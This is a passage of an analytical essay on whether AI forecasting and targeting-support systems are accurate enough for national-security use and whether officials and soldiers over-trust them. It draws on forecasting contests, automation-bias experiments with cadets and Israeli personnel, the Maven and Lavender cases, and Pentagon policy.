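A contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids it by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the gap between forecasting 61% and 50% for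 an event that then happens, while a 0.26-point lead is the gap between 50.1% and 50%.

The professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings, and a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12.08 points. A government that picked an AI forecaster without checking its record could therefore do much worse than these headlines suggest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026.

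Both ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests mix geopolitics with other subjects, so a tie overall could hide a weakness on wars and coups. Even so, the results make Roff's claim that AI "cannot understand context from the text it ingests" out of date, at least for an official's purposes. These systems search the news, judge which reports are relevant and turn them into probabilities about as accurate as experts'. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that, for one question, an AI agent interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. That is far beyond what the word lists and event coding Roff examined could do.

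De Neufville works with the company that built the agent, but admits having doubted a year earlier that language models could match the best people on political questions. The systems still make mistakes, and are sometimes overconfident or apply probability incorrectly. They also can't supply missing facts, and reading public news better may not reveal what an enemy commander has decided in private, so Roff's 2019 point about scarce data on the adversary still holds.

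### Planning for failed predictions

Some strategists would rather prepare for surprise than forecast it. In 2011 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that prediction in national security is so difficult that the government should invest in equipment and procedures that can cope with rapid change. This seems wise for the outbreaks of conflict that models tend to miss.

CNAS replies that the choice between forecasting and flexibility is false, because designers who leave room on a ship or aircraft for later upgrades still have to guess which threats will emerge and how much room the upgrades will need. This is right, but a flexible design can tolerate a rougher guess.

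CNAS's example from Iraq is less convincing. The Pentagon knew by 2003 that roadside bombs threatened its Humvees, but it did not make better-protected vehicles a priority until 2007, and then fielded more than 10,000 in less than a year. CNAS argues that forecasts of rising bomb attacks could have brought the switch forward. They might have, but the Pentagon already knew about the danger, and a more precise warning would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

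## Do officials and soldiers trust such systems too much?

In the few experiments on military personnel, most participants did not trust AI advice too much, and the largest study found that they trusted it less than advice from human intelligence officers. None of these experiments tested the senior officials Roff had in mind, who read political forecasts. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran are more worrying, but they are better evidence of how fast armies now work and how much error commanders accept than of misplaced trust.

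In her 2020 paper, Roff predicted that policymakers, commanders and diplomats would rely more and more on forecasting systems, "dazzled by their promise". She warned them not to be "lackadaisical and overly trusting". She reported no experiment on this and didn't mention automation bias by name, although psychologists had been studying it since the 1990s.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's software failed to tell friend from enemy, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that should be followed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is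 Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Confidence instead of trust

In 2024 Roff told the Carnegie Council that she would be happy if people stopped using "trust" and "trustworthy" about AI, because trust belongs to relationships between people who share a history. She also thinks buyers trust AI products too easily, assuming that a product from Google or Meta must be good because the company's engineers are clever and well paid, much as they might trust a friend of a friend.

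She prefers "justified confidence", which comes from testing a system under stated conditions and working out how often it fails. Suppose software that recognises tanks is right on 950 of 1,000 desert photographs, a score of 95%. A standard calculation gives a true accuracy of between about 94% and 96% in similar conditions. If it had been right on 19 of 20 photographs, the score would still be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Neither test would justify much confidence in the software in a jungle, where its cameras would record things that were not in its training data.

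This is a better standard than trust, but it will be hard to meet for forecasts of rare events such as wars, because there are few cases to test them on.

Roff had already tried to get testing into Pentagon policy. She was a special government expert for the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, and describes herself as the primary author of its AI ethics principles. She says the supporting document is between 70 and 90 pages long, with many of those pages covering testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. She told the Carnegie Council that the military was short of people skilled in this work, and of test ranges and time to use them.

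She also dislikes the phrase "human in the loop", which people often use to mean that a person must approve what a machine proposes. She would rather ask what that person needs in order to do the job properly, for example how many alerts they can attend to and what the screen should show. Engineers know how much acceleration a pilot can withstand before passing out, but she said there were no comparable benchmarks for human thinking. This seems right, and the lack of benchmarks is a good reason to run experiments on the people who use these systems as well as on the software.

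Roff was especially doubtful about language models because they make things up. She asked of a ChatGPT for the military, "What are you going to use it for?" She said one might help write memos if somebody checked them, or be useful in psychological operations, but she didn't see the benefit in combat operations. She also worried that officials who had spent heavily on a system would find it hard to abandon. Within two years the US military was using a language model to help choose targets in a war, so her doubts did not reflect the Pentagon's direction, though they may still prove right about the risks.

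### Would you change your answer?

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

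People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with some knowledge know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. This fits Roff's view that officials should learn how such systems work, although it suggests that a short briefing could make matters worse. But people are right to drop a wrong answer after good advice, so how often they changed their answers cannot show whether they trusted the AI too much.

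People who already had a fairly high opinion of AI were also much more likely to follow an algorithm described as well tested. Roff might welcome this, although the participants saw only one sentence about testing and no failure rates. Because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, the "tested" algorithm was no more accurate than the other. A similar claim about testing in a sales brochure could presumably have the same effect.

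In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
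| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the algorithm. The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes towards it, so these don't easily explain the gap.

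The last row of the table is much less reliable, because its numbers look too high to measure algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in about half of these, or 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, nearly nine in ten. Yet the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right without help, so in most of the 258 rounds they had probably chosen the right answer before they saw the advice. The count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. Confidence in a first answer probably explains most of these cases, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge only that it could explain some.

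The cadets' resistance to bad advice is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots came into wide use in between. They argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much, but they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The cadets were also at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. And the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. A statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference between the groups.

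### The Israeli experiments

The most realistic evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare*, which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July 2026. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

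*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans rather than a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This difference disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind a recommendation. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, these explanations also led participants to evaluate the system's advice more thoughtfully.

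The study is good evidence that soldiers do not approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to hesitate. A researcher can mark an answer about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, but whether to approve a strike that might kill civilians is partly a moral judgement. Participants who wanted more proof from an unfamiliar machine may simply have been careful. The comparison could also miss a tendency to trust all intelligence too much, because soldiers who were too quick to approve strikes from either source would show no bias towards the machine. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

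In this study, explanations removed the soldiers' extra reluctance to rely on the machine. This complicates Roff's advice to look "under the hood", because she expected officials who understood a system better to rely on it less, or at least more cautiously. Removing that reluctance helps if the machine is accurate, but a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation could do harm.

Other research suggests that military users are wary. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put people through realistic simulations of moral decisions in battle and found that they may not give any weight to a decision-support system's output. In a survey experiment for Brookings, US officers rated their trust in nine hypothetical military uses of AI and generally questioned the merits of working with such machines. Officers may act differently when they are tired and facing many targets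 than they say they would in a survey, so the Australian simulations are probably the better guide.

### Why leaders might behave differently

A cadet looking at an aircraft could check the advice against a picture, but a minister reading a forecast of unrest can't check it against events that haven't happened yet. The forecast may also reach the minister as a line in a briefing, after an analyst has removed the probability and the name of the model. Officials could then rely on an algorithm without knowing it, so being cautious about AI would not protect them.

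Missed warnings may be more dangerous than false alarms. Researchers distinguish between errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission. But conflict models are worst at predicting violence in places that have been peaceful, so an official who stops watching a country because the model gives no warning may be making the most serious mistake.

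Better forecasts could make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who have repeatedly seen a system succeed have less reason to check it. As AI forecasts approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters, Roff's concern about reliance may become more important, while her criticisms of the technology become less important.

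There is little evidence about whether leaders now trust such systems too much. The analysts who filtered EMBERS alerts through their usual methods don't seem to have trusted them too much, but they were specialists, and nobody reported what their superiors did. Researchers could test for excessive trust fairly easily by giving officials the same crisis forecast with different track records attached and seeing whether a record of 55% accuracy changed their decisions less than a record of 90%.

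### Maven in Iran and Lavender in Gaza

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify and prioritise targets. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people work that took 2,000 people in 2003. During the 2026 war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds". Georgia Tech (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to find and prioritise targets.

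That is one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. Judging whether officers trusted Maven too much would require knowing how often it was wrong and how often they noticed, but the published accounts of its speed give neither figure.

The reports about Israel's Lavender system are more specific and more disputed. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine, which said that the Israeli military had used AI to select more than 30,000 targets in Gaza with minimal human input, and had ignored a false positive rate of 10%. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes claims that the human check lasted less than a minute, and suggests that automation bias, pressure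 to produce targets and analysts' fatigue were all likely causes.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references intelligence, according to Sharma in the Journal of Defence Studies. According to *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, the military's procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. The military also told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its AI tools had "minimised collateral damage". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

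If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem in Gaza was not mainly automation bias. Suppose the software flagged 30,000 people, one in ten of them by mistake. A commander who believed the system was always right would be trusting it too much, but one who knew about the 3,000 mistakes and approved the strikes anyway would understand its accuracy and have a very high tolerance for killing the wrong people. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers would help with the first commander but not the second. Roff's idea of inductive risk is more useful here than her warning about reliance, because it concerns how much error is acceptable when errors can kill people.

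The Israeli experiments don't settle the dispute. Soldiers in a study have no quota to fill and no superior waiting for the next target, and they know researchers are watching. Even if they are cautious in those conditions, they might become careless after weeks of war.

Shereshevsky thinks speed and scale are a deeper risk than automation bias. In his example, a human team might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. Without that limit, an army could cause far more destruction even if officers checked every recommendation properly. As one remedy, he and Yuval Shany have explored a presumption that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds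 a fixed threshold. He says this part of his argument is theoretical, and an army intent on destruction might manage it without AI.

### Rules for software that only advises

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. It calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But it deals with weapons, and software that recommends a target for an officer to approve is not itself a weapon. A commander could apparently comply fully with the directive while officers approved recommendations they had no time to check. Whether the Pentagon has since extended the policy to such software is unconfirmed.

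IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls this software a neglected source of military risk, because it can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". Dorsey (2026) similarly argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' red lines on autonomous weapons set a low bar and draw attention away from the targeting tools the companies are already helping to build. Anthropic sought such limits on the use of its models in a dispute with the Pentagon that began in February 2026.

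This criticism is fair, though some rules do apply to decision-support software. The law of war applies to every strike. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which covers AI capabilities in general and urges states to train users to avoid automation bias. But the declaration doesn't require this training, and evaluating a training course is harder than announcing one.

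IAPS recommends clearer human accountability, better training, purchasing standards and more research on reliability. The purchasing standards could include a test of officers and software together. Testers would mix known errors into the software's recommendations, present them to officers at the speed of a real operation, and count how many errors the officers caught and how many good recommendations they rejected. This would require the kind of skilled testers that Roff said the Pentagon was struggling to find.
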